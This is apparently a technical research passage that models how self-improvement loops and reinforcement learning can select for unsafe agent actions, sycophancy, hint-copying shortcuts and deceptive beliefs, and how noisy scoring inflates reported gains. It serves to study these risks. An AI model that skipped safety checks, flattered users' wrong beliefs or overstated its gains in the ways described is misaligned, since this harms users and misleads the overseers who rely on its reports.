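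*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a general bound that shows the same pattern. It covers sampling n answers from a model and keeping the best, which is equivalent to choosing among n candidates. The expected gain, in standard deviations, is at most √(2(ln n − (n−1)/n)). That is 1.55 for 8 candidates and 1.92 for 16, both about a tenth above the true values. The bound holds only if extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution. If a proposer occasionally produces an exceptionally good candidate, extra candidates add more than the table shows.

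Adding generations increases selection far more than adding candidates to each generation. Each generation starts from the last winner, so the intensities add up. The last column of the table shows the total when a loop divides 80 candidates equally among its generations. Twenty generations of 4 give more than twice the selection of five generations of 16, so the total number of candidates in a run is a poor measure of selection pressure.

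Loops that keep several parents select less intensely. If a large population keeps its top fraction p, the intensity is φ(x)/p, where x is the cutoff score. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the breeder's equation, gives 2.06 for the top 5% and 1.27 for the top 25%. The intensity is slightly lower in small populations. Keeping the top 25% gives 1.21 when that means the best 5 of 20 agents, and 1.14 when it means the best 2 of 8.

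### How much one choice can convey

Picking one of eight equally likely candidates takes three yes-or-no answers, because each answer halves the number of candidates left. A choice among K candidates therefore conveys at most log₂ K bits, and ten generations of the running example convey at most 30 bits. The figure is lower if the proposer writes near-duplicates or if some candidates are more likely to win from the start.

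Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a similar limit for biological evolution in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without it. The information gained in one generation of copying is at most the number of individuals that selection picks, times a measure of how unequal the individuals' chances of being picked were. For a loop that keeps one of eight, this also comes to 3 bits. They also show that selection cannot specify a trait more precisely than it specifies the genes behind it, so the 30 bits have to cover everything about the agent, including its task skills and safety traits.

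Choosing one of eight candidates can make any property at most eight times as likely in the winner as in a random candidate. If one candidate in 100 lacks a confirmation step, the next parent will lack it at most 8% of the time, even if omitting the step guarantees the top score. Over ten generations, the maximum factor is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. An outcome with a one-in-a-trillion chance in a run without selection would then have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance with it.

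This rules out an elaborate new trait that requires many unlikely edits, but it does little to rule out a modest rise in unsafe actions, which may need only a few deleted lines. A long description doesn't by itself make a trait unlikely, since a language model can write a whole new procedure in one edit.

### When the score measures safety

The simplest case is a loop that selects on the safety trait itself, keeping whichever candidate has the lowest measured unsafe-action rate. The winner's measured rate is on average i measured standard deviations below the mean. The measured standard deviation is the real one divided by √reliability, and only a share of the winner's lead equal to the reliability is real. Multiplying these together gives the direct response:

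response = intensity × √reliability × real standard deviation × transmission

The 100-case safety test has a reliability of 0.31. With 8 candidates and full transmission, the unsafe-action rate should fall by 1.42 × √0.31 × 2, or about 1.6 points, in the first generation. The response must slow in later generations, because at a constant pace the rate would fall below zero in the seventh. If the candidates' spread stays constant on the logit scale and the test becomes less reliable as unsafe actions become rarer, the rate falls from 10% to about 3% over ten generations. Even a short loop with a noisy test can therefore change a trait substantially if it selects on that trait directly.

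### When the score leaves safety out

Most of the loops described so far select only on task scores, so any response in safety is a correlated one. It follows from the same reasoning with one more step. The winner's true score is above average by i × √(score reliability) real standard deviations. For each standard deviation that a candidate's true score lies above average, its unsafe-action rate lies above average by r standard deviations, where r is the genetic correlation between the two. The next generation keeps the transmitted share of that excess:

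correlated response = intensity × √(score reliability) × genetic correlation × real standard deviation of the safety trait × transmission

A positive r means that better scorers take more unsafe actions.

In the running example, the score has a reliability of 0.30, so its square root is about 0.55. If the correlation r is 0.3 and transmission is complete, the unsafe-action rate rises by 1.42 × 0.55 × 0.3 × 2, or about 0.47 points, per generation. Over ten generations it rises by 4.7 points, from 10% to 14.7%. With a correlation of 0.8 it would rise to 22.5%, and with a correlation of −0.3 it would fall to 5.3%. A correlation of about 0.64 would raise the rate to 20%, and one of only 0.06 would raise it to 11%.

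These results depend on three assumptions:

- The best child always replaces its parent, even if it scores lower than the parent did.
- The variances and the correlation stay the same for all ten generations.
- Neither trait approaches a floor or ceiling.

The second assumption also depends on the scale. If the spread is constant on the logit scale, it widens in percentage points as the rate rises, and the two increases end at 15.7% and 31% instead of 14.7% and 22.5%. These figures are all averages over many runs, and drift can move a single run far from them.

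The same formula predicts the improvement in the score itself, which provides a check. The real standard deviation of the score is about 3.3 points, so the score should rise by 2.6 points per generation, from 50% to about 76% after ten, which would be a very successful loop. The ratio of the two responses doesn't depend on the intensity or the reliability. With r at 0.3, the unsafe-action rate rises by 0.3 × 2/3.3, or 0.18 points, for every real point of score. The better harnesses in Xu's experiments gained about 5 points, which would imply about 0.9 points more unsafe actions, or 2.4 points with r at 0.8. If the proposer's well-aimed edits produced part of the gain, the rise due to selection would be even smaller.

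The genetic correlation is the least certain number in the calculation, and it is hard to measure. Noise in both tests hides it, so that

measured correlation = r × √(score reliability × safety reliability)

With 100 tasks and 100 safety cases, a true correlation of 0.3 would produce a measured correlation of only 0.09. Using all 80 candidates in the running example, the estimate of the true correlation would be 0.3 ± 0.4, consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. Detecting the correlation reliably would take more than 900 candidates with these tests, but only about 130 if each candidate took ten times as many tasks and cases. The two tests should also be separate. If the experimenter counts unsafe actions during the scored tasks, one lucky shortcut can raise both a candidate's task score and its count of unsafe actions, even though its children will not repeat the shortcut.

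### Several traits at once

A loop may select on more than its developer intended. For example, a language model acting as judge may mark down an agent that deletes files without asking, even though nobody told it to consider safety. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) gives the standard method for separating such effects, which starts by regressing reproductive success on all the measured traits together. In a loop, reproductive success is whether a candidate became a parent, and the traits are its score and its unsafe-action rate. Each slope, or *selection gradient*, estimates how strongly the loop selects on one trait when the others are held constant.

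In matrix form, the gradients are β = P⁻¹S, where S lists the selection differentials and P holds the variances and covariances of the measured traits. The responses are R = Gβ, where G holds the variances and covariances of the real, inherited values. The first equation describes selection within a generation, and the second describes inheritance. In a retrospective on the method, Svensson (2023) quotes Lande and Arnold insisting that selection acts on the traits organisms show, whatever their genetic basis, but that the evolutionary response depends on genetic variation.

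In the running example, the winner's measured score is 8.5 points above average and the variance of measured scores is 36, so the gradient on the score is 8.5/36, or 0.24. The winner's measured unsafe-action rate is 0.47 points above average, but the gradient on it is zero because the score accounts for all of that difference. The inherited covariance between the two traits is 0.3 × 3.3 × 2, or about 2. Multiplying it by 0.24 gives the same response as before, 0.47 points.

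The one-trait breeder's equation, applied to the unsafe-action rate, multiplies the winner's excess of 0.47 points by the heritability of 0.31 and predicts a rise of only 0.14 points. This is too low by a factor of three because luck in the safety test played no part in choosing the winner, so on average none of the winner's excess is luck.

The regression works only if it includes the selected traits that are correlated with the safety trait. Suppose a loop also rewards speed, and fast agents skip confirmation steps. If the regression omits speed, the loop will appear to select directly for unsafe actions. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that selection on an unmeasured, correlated trait can make the response run opposite to the prediction, often with no advance sign of a problem.

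### Adding safety to the score

Breeders who want several improvements at once select on an index, a weighted sum of traits. A loop could do the same by subtracting w points from a candidate's score for every percentage point of its measured unsafe-action rate. The responses can be calculated from the same matrices, and for the running example with the 100-case safety test they are as follows.

| Penalty (w) | Score gain, r = 0.3 | Change in unsafe rate, r = 0.3 | Score gain, r = 0.8 | Change in unsafe rate, r = 0.8 |
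|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | +0.47 | 2.6 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | +0.79 |
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.43 | 1.3 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.96 | 0.0 | −0.48 |

All changes are in percentage points per generation. When the correlation is 0.3, a penalty of 0.5 points stops the rise and reduces the score gain by about a tenth. When the correlation is 0.8, most of the rise remains under the same penalty. A penalty of 1.3 points stops it but reduces the score gain by about two thirds, because few candidates are both better at the tasks and no less safe.

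The penalty that just stops the unsafe-action rate from rising equals r times the ratio of the score's real standard deviation to the rate's, so it doesn't depend on how noisy the safety test is. Noise does make the penalty reduce the score gain more, though not by much here. With 1,000 cases per candidate instead of 100, holding the rate steady would reduce the score gain by 8% rather than 10% at the lower correlation, and by 61% rather than 68% at the higher one. A developer who can't run a long safety test on every candidate can therefore still get most of the benefit from a short one.

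A safety test is only a proxy for safety in use, which limits what a penalty can achieve. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this problem with simulated models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Every belief has an alignment signal, which affects the model's test result, and a true value, which the test can't measure. Models with better test results leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

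In the simplest version, children are exact copies and no new beliefs enter. Eicher ran each setting 50 times and varied the correlation between signal and true value from 0 to 1. Test results ended at about 0.4 at every correlation. The average true value ended near 0 when the correlation was 0 and at 0.40 when it was 1. These results match the formula for a correlated response. Because the two quantities have the same spread, true value should rise by the correlation times the rise in the test result.

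The share of deceptive beliefs can mislead because it can grow while the average true value barely moves. With no correlation, the share ended at 35%, compared with 25% in a random draw, because selection favoured good signals and about half of the beliefs with good signals have negative true values. When Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, with only 10% coming from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. The 10% and 32% figures measure different things, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that happen to have a good signal and a negative true value.

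Eicher also tried changing the test during the run. Raising the correlation over time cut the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test results. Rewriting questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving the correlation, lowered the average true value. The best version combined both changes with a supply of new beliefs. It raised true value and cut the deceptive share by about 9 points, while test results stayed the same. Eicher compared each version only with the baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the best one needed all three changes. The simulation also illustrates how much depends on the correlations, but Eicher chose them as inputs, so it gives no evidence about their size in real agents.

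### What ends the response

A response can't continue at 0.47 points per generation forever. In farm animals, the usual explanation is that selection uses up variation. Once every animal in a herd carries the favourable version of a gene, that gene can't add to the response any further.

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson calculated a limit on how far selection can move a trait in a small population. According to *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, the total advance is 2N times the gain in the first generation, where N is the effective population size, and half of it occurs within about 1.4N generations. The result holds for genes whose effects add up and which selection fixes only slowly. Applied to the running example, where N is 1, it would cap the total rise in unsafe actions at about 0.9 points.

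That cap would be a mistake, because Robertson's theory assumes sexual inheritance and no new mutation. In breeding, each generation reshuffles what is left of the starting stock of genes. A single-parent loop has nothing to reshuffle, so if the proposer stopped editing, all eight children would be identical and the response would end at once. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that selection among clones removes variation very quickly and that only mutation can restore it. In the loop, the proposer's edits add new variation every generation, so the response can continue for as long as they keep producing a real spread of 2 points in the unsafe-action rate.

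Robertson's limit is more relevant to a system that mostly recombines a fixed library of skills or prompts. With an effective size of 5, such a system could gain at most ten times what it gained in the first generation, and half of that total would arrive by the seventh. According to *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, breeders with a fixed stock who pick only a few extreme parents get a larger response at first but a smaller one in the long run. The long-run loss matters little for a loop that will stop after ten generations.

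Interactions between edits can stop progress much sooner. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) discuss a standard model in which a genome changes one site at a time until any single change would make it worse. About three quarters of the sites change before that point if they don't interact, but if every site affects every other, a genome of L sites improves only about ln(3L − 1) times. For five million sites, that is about 17 improvements. By this formula, a harness with 100 fully interacting parts, each with four settings, would stop improving after about six changes. Real harnesses probably fall between these extremes, and a proposer can get past some of these stopping points by changing several parts in one edit.

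The genetic correlation can also change, even while the variation lasts. A loop's first improvements may be repairs, such as fixing a tool call that crashes, which raise the score without affecting safety. Once the easy repairs are done, later gains may come from skipping checks. If the correlation were zero for five generations and 0.8 for the next five, the expected unsafe-action rate would be unchanged in a safety test halfway through but about 6 points higher by the end.

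## Testing the predictions in loops that train language models

A loop that runs for only a few generations gives little chance to check the correlated-response formula, which requires a spread, a correlation and a degree of inheritance. Loops that train a model's weights are easier to study because they select among individual answers rather than whole agents. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or a test scores them, and training makes answers like the best ones more likely. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much an unscored or installed trait changed in such loops and compared this with a calculation.

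### A judge that chooses the training data

The first was a five-week project by a single researcher, who fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept two of the six, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the disposition again on held-out prompts. The runs differed in the judge and in the sources of the candidates and alternatives.

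The researcher scored both dispositions from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score is the share of answers that pick the risky gamble. For insecure code, the model answers three fixed questions about its own coding habits, and its original version rates how insecure the answers are. The insecure-code score therefore measures how a model describes its code, which may differ from the code it writes.

The prediction uses two measurements from each round. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the six candidate answers' scores on the disposition, and *agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Their product estimates the selection differential, which is the mean score of the two kept answers minus the mean of all six. With a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average 0.2 above the mean of all six.

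Strictly, the product should also include the selection intensity. The best two of six draws from a bell curve lie on average 1.27 and 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, so the intensity is 0.95, and leaving it out hardly changes the result. If the standard deviation is calculated from the six candidates themselves, the factor rises to 1.00, because samples of six understate the true spread by about 5%. The factor happens to be close to 1 because the judge keeps two of six. It would be about 1.27 if the judge kept only one, and about 0.70 if it kept three.

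The bell curve also describes gambling poorly, since an answer either picks the risky gamble or doesn't. The arithmetic below assumes that the judge always favours risky answers, so agreement is 1.

| Risky answers among the six | Spread | Kept mean minus pool mean | Difference divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
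| 5 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The product is thus right on average but can be off by a factor of two for a single prompt. Across 367 rounds, it predicted the actual differentials with an R² of 0.80. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the agreement comes from the same judge scores that decide which answers survive, so a high R² mostly confirms the arithmetic. The rounds are also not independent tests, because rounds in the same run share a history. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* used one value per run for this reason.

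For inheritance, the researcher used the simplest possible rule, that the model's next score equals the mean score of the answers it trained on. This rule assumes complete transmission. Over 340 rounds, its predictions were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

Forecasting a whole run is a harder test. The researcher took the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the pool from the first round, held them fixed and applied the rule repeatedly. The predicted final score was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. However, a forecast of no change is a weak baseline for runs that move this far. A better baseline would be a cruder rule that predicts every run will end at the top of the scale if first-round agreement was positive and at the bottom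 if it was negative.

### Early levelling-off and diverging runs

The error of the no-change forecast is the average distance the runs had moved from their starting scores. That distance was 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so more than 70% of the movement came in the first round.

This is probably because selection used up the spread. If a share p of answers picks the gamble, their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is one half and zero when all the answers are the same. A run that starts at 0.5 with an agreement of 0.6 rises by 0.3 in its first round, to 0.8, and can then rise by at most 0.2. Once all six candidates gamble, the judge can't select for or against gambling.

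Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a version of this for models that train repeatedly on their own selected outputs. In their model, a user picks one of K outputs, with a preference for those of higher reward r, and the next model learns from the picks. The average of eʳ then rises in each round by at least

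((K − 1)/K) × Var(eʳ)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, and the variance shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Theirs is the variance of the reward itself, so the result covers the judge experiment only as far as the judge's preferences follow the disposition.

Adding variation should restart a stalled loop, and it did in the one run that tested this. After the researcher added answers from the original model to a pool that had lost its variation, the judge's choices moved the score again. In another run, after the score had climbed almost to its maximum, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answers. Agreement became −1 and the score fell.

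Agreement also changed without intervention, and this caused most of the remaining forecast error. A judge may favour risky answers in one pool and cautious ones in another, depending on what else the answers contain, and each round of training changes the pool. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, some scores rose and others fell. A forecast that holds agreement at its first-round value predicts the same direction for all these runs, so it must be wrong about some of them. The correlated-response formula has the same weakness when used with a constant genetic correlation.

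The researcher therefore also simulated the loop with noise in the measurement of the score, the judge's choices and the effect of training. Simulated final scores had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 in the real runs, and both kinds of run changed direction about 1.2 times on average. Bands meant to contain 80% of the real final scores contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide. The simulated and real runs match partly because the researcher set the size of the noise from the errors in the real runs. A band is still the right form for such a forecast, since a single number would not show that a run might go the other way.

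### The Price equation for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rewards raise or lower the probability of each answer, rather than only training the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation for this case in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training makes it more or less common by shifting probability between answers.

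Give every answer a trait score s, for instance 1 if it follows a hint from the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over everything the model might answer, with each answer weighted by its probability. One training step changes these probabilities. Let ω be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The new average of s is then the old average of ωs, so

ΔT = E(ωs) − E(s)

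The new probabilities must add up to one, which means that the average of ω is 1. Multiplying E(s) by E(ω) therefore changes nothing, and the right-hand side becomes E(ωs) − E(ω)E(s), the covariance of ω and s. If the score of a given answer can itself change by Δs, there is a second term:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

This is the equation from the four-agent example, with answers in place of agents and ω in place of an agent's number of children divided by the average number. For a trait visible in the text, Δs is zero, because an answer that follows the hint does so no matter which version of the model wrote it.

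If a model follows the hint 40% of the time before a training step and 50% after it, ω is 1.25 for answers that follow the hint and 0.83 for the others. The covariance is then 0.4 × 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.1, which necessarily equals the 10-point rise. Nobody can calculate ω until the updated model exists. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the same split for natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods, and describes it as a notational partition of change.

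A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Soubki and colleagues estimate the covariance from a sample. They draw answers from the old model, compute each answer's probability under the old and new models, and calculate the covariance between the ratio of those probabilities and the trait. To see how many answers this takes, they built a toy model with 8,192 question-answer pairs, small enough for an exact calculation. With 64 or more sampled pairs per update, the accumulated estimate ended within about 0.005 of the exact value.

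The toy model also isolates the effect of the correlation, because its rewards depended only on a hidden quality of each answer and were the same in every setting. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality. When no answer had the trait, training could not produce it.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

For a test on a real language model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four options. In five conditions, each prompt included a user's guess at the answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A sixth condition had no guesses. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers to each. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 whether or not it matched the guess, and any other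 answer earned 0.

The test of hint-following used 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named a different wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it is bad at arithmetic, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, the effect of the hint stayed near zero. The accumulated covariance, averaged over the three runs, ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

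The dividing line makes sense because copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing among four options, whereas copying one that is right half the time earns twice as much. The answers were limited to 16 tokens, which left a very small model little room to work anything out. "Hitchhiking" suggests a looser connection than there was, because following hints directly raised the score, as skipping confirmation steps would for an agent that finishes tasks faster by doing so. The result shows that a correct reward doesn't prevent training from favouring a shortcut when the shortcut raises the score on the training questions. It doesn't show how strongly training would favour hints in a larger model that could do the sums, since that model would gain much less from copying.

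### Traits inside the model

A trait can also be a pattern of internal activity. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tracked its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into thousands of features. Before training, they picked five features that were most active in correct answers, five that were most active in wrong answers, and five that had almost no correlation with correctness.

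In the first version of the experiment, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they were measuring. This kept each answer's feature scores fixed, so the second term of the equation was zero. Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98. The correlations between features and correctness before training were more useful for prediction, and they mostly gave the right direction of change.

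Here too, the features changed early and levelled off after three to five updates. The model was still learning at that point, since the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. Either the features no longer varied much across answers, or they no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

When the team trained all the layers, the second term also contributed to the change. For the five features associated with correct answers, it was on average about 55% as large as the measured change. One of them, feature 27505, became less active over the first three updates even though selection favoured it. In the first run, selection raised its activity by about 0.10, but training also made the feature respond less strongly to the same text, which lowered its activity by about 0.15. The initial estimates effectively rested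 on only 6 to 12 samples, so the team repeated the measurement with 512 fresh answers from each version of the model. Both effects kept their signs in all three runs. A trait can therefore decrease even when it correlates positively with the reward.

### Predicting the direction before training

To make a forecast, an experimenter has to replace ω with something measurable in advance, and the reward is the obvious candidate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this for models trained on human preferences. For a small amount of training pressure β, they show that the change in a behaviour is approximately β times its covariance with the reward, measured in the model before training. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, that comes to

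β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 for a behaviour that occurs in 10% of answers and about 0.01 for one that occurs in 1%, so the same difference in reward changes the frequency of the rarer behaviour about a ninth as much.

They tested the sign of this prediction on questions in which the user states a wrong belief. For each question they wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed received the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others.

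Keeping the best of several answers involves no training, which makes the prediction easier. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested a similar formula in training runs.

This 2025 paper examined a theory that links changes in a model's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible words) to the covariance between each word's log-probability and how much better than average the answer containing it scored. The entropy changes and the covariance were only weakly correlated. The suggested explanation is that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in training. A forecast based on rewards has to assume how the optimizer turns them into new probabilities, whereas Soubki and colleagues measure the new probabilities directly.

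A small differential can also explain why training leaves a trait unchanged. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed on topics such as immigration and climate change. Training one model to imitate a set of real chat transcripts raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers mostly moved opinions by 0.1 or less, although one method shifted answers on climate change by up to 0.27. The two answers in a pair usually expressed nearly the same opinion, so choosing between them put little selection pressure on opinions. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with clearly different opinions, the same training methods changed the models' opinions, by amounts that depended on the method.

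### What carries over to loops that edit prompts or code

These results apply fairly directly to self-improvement loops that train weights. In a loop that edits only the harness, the same formula gives much smaller changes because the candidates vary less. Each answer is either unsafe or not, so if 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, their standard deviation can be as high as 30 percentage points. With an agreement of 0.3, keeping two of six answers would raise the unsafe rate by up to about 9 points in one round. The candidates in the running example are whole agents, and their unsafe-action rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points. With the same agreement between measured score and unsafe-action rate, keeping the best of eight agents raises the rate by about 0.9 points.

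Weight training also makes many more choices than a harness loop. Each run of the hint experiment scored 12,800 answers as right or wrong, which could convey up to 12,800 bits, compared with at most 30 bits in ten generations of the running example. Luck largely averages out over thousands of answers, but much less over the ten winners of a single-parent loop. If runs of the judge experiment could diverge because of the random seed alone, differences between runs of a harness loop should be even larger relative to the change that selection causes.

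The early levelling-off probably doesn't carry over to harness loops. When a model trains on its own selected answers, the next candidates come from a narrower pool, but in a harness loop the proposer's edits can keep restoring variation among the candidates. A small change in the first generation of a harness loop therefore doesn't show that most of the change is over.

The starting point also differs, because the judge experiment began with models that had deliberately been given a strong disposition, so the judge had plenty of variation to select from. Ordinary agents may all share a safeguard, and selection can't remove it until the proposer writes a candidate without it. Neither experiment measured how often that happens.

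Inheritance is simpler in weight training, at least for traits visible in the text, because an answer's score never changes and so the second term of the Price equation is zero. In a harness loop, a child agent is an edited copy of its parent and may behave differently, so the analysis must always include the second term, which contains the proposer's bias.

The first term is easy to calculate in a single-parent loop. Only the winner has children, so the covariance is the winner's unsafe-action rate minus the average of all eight candidates, and it can be calculated before the next generation exists. Forecasting the whole run from the first generation is much harder. The judge experiment could estimate agreement from six answers to each of many prompts, while the first generation of a harness loop has only eight candidates. With short tests, even all 80 candidates from a full run would give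 a very uncertain estimate of the genetic correlation, so an experimenter would need to pool candidates from many runs or test each one for much longer.

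## How noise in the score weakens selection and inflates reported gains

The candidate with the best of several noisy scores is usually lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In the running example, the winner leads its generation by 8.5 points, but only 2.6 of them are real, and the rest disappear on new tasks. Adding candidates raises the real and lucky parts of the lead in the same proportion, so it doesn't fix the problem.

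### Shared and separate errors

A loop usually has to decide whether its best candidate should replace the *incumbent*, the version currently in use. Litao Hu and Yutong Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* models this decision with two kinds of error:

measured gain over the incumbent = real gain + shared error + separate error

The candidates share an error because they are all compared with the same incumbent on the same test items. If the incumbent does unusually badly on those items, every candidate looks better by the same amount. The separate error is each candidate's own luck. Only the separate error affects which candidate comes first, so it is the only noise that reduces the reliability of that choice. The shared error matters when the loop compares the winner with the incumbent.

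Suppose four candidates are on average 7 points worse than the incumbent, and their real accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points. These figures are close to what Hu and Tang measured when a model with 7 billion parameters kept rewriting its instructions for one task. Suppose also that a 16-item test adds a separate error for each candidate, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and an error shared by all candidates, with a standard deviation of 6. The shared error doesn't change the spread between candidates, so their measured results have a standard deviation of √(49 + 49), or 9.9 points, and a reliability of 0.5. With a selection intensity of 1.03 for four candidates, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is 10.2 points, of which 5.1 are real. The winner therefore appears 3.2 points better than the incumbent but is actually 1.9 points worse.

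*Greedy acceptance* replaces the incumbent whenever the best candidate has a higher measured score. In this example, this would happen in about six generations out of ten, mostly those in which the shared error favoured the candidates. The accepted winners would show an average gain of nearly 9 points, although their real accuracy would be about the same as the incumbent's. Greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms. If all the errors were separate, the best threshold for acceptance would be a measured gain equal to the average harm times the ratio of error variance to real variance, here 7 × 49/49, or 7 points.

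### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the Qwen model received the current instruction and four failures, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) and GSM8K. Hu and Tang measured each instruction's *held-out* accuracy on a separate set of 600 items that the loops never used for selection.

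Most rewrites after the first did harm. On TREC, at least 75% of first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task. When the researchers chose winners on 16 items, the winner's real lead over its generation was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Ordinary noise can explain a figure as low as 1%. The 7B model's rewrites for Banking77 had a real standard deviation of only 0.6 points, and a separate error of 6 points in each score would give a reliability of 0.36/36.36, or about 1%.

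Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the bell-curve model's predicted ratio of real to measured lead was off by 0.064 on average. The inputs came from the same data as the outcomes, so this mainly shows that the bell curve is a tolerable approximation. In a harder test, the distribution of real effects came from separate pilot runs. For changes that 16-item loops accepted in their first generation, the predicted average overstatement was 9.0 points and the actual average was 9.1. Some individual tasks had much larger errors, such as Banking77, where the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the actual one was 12.9.

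Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses before running four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. In greedy loops with 16 selection items, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the score rose by 12.5 points in the 16-item loops while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 ± 0.7 points. Using 256 items also produced better instructions on TREC, where it raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

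The same problem affects established prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites an instruction after analyzing failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. The table compares the gains implied by their validation scores with the gains on held-out data. It also includes greedy loops that started from a good instruction instead of a single sentence.

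| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Greedy loop, good start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
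| Greedy loop, good start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the number of validation items, because a smaller set let it try more programs with the same number of evaluations. In longer runs with 2,250 evaluations, it had collected 91 programs with 16 items and only 9 with 256. The extra search made up for the poorer selection, but having more programs also made it more likely that the top score was inflated by luck, and on TREC the reported gain was 26.5 points too high.

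The winner's curse is milder in some settings. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. On the items used to choose it, the winning prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value, a nearly equal-weighted average over the shortlisted prompts. The best prompt should beat that average anyway, so not all of the excess is luck. When they repeatedly chose the winner on half of the items and scored it on the other half, the excess was 0.7 to 0.9 points smaller, and this reduction is a better estimate of the luck.

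### Checking a gain on unused items

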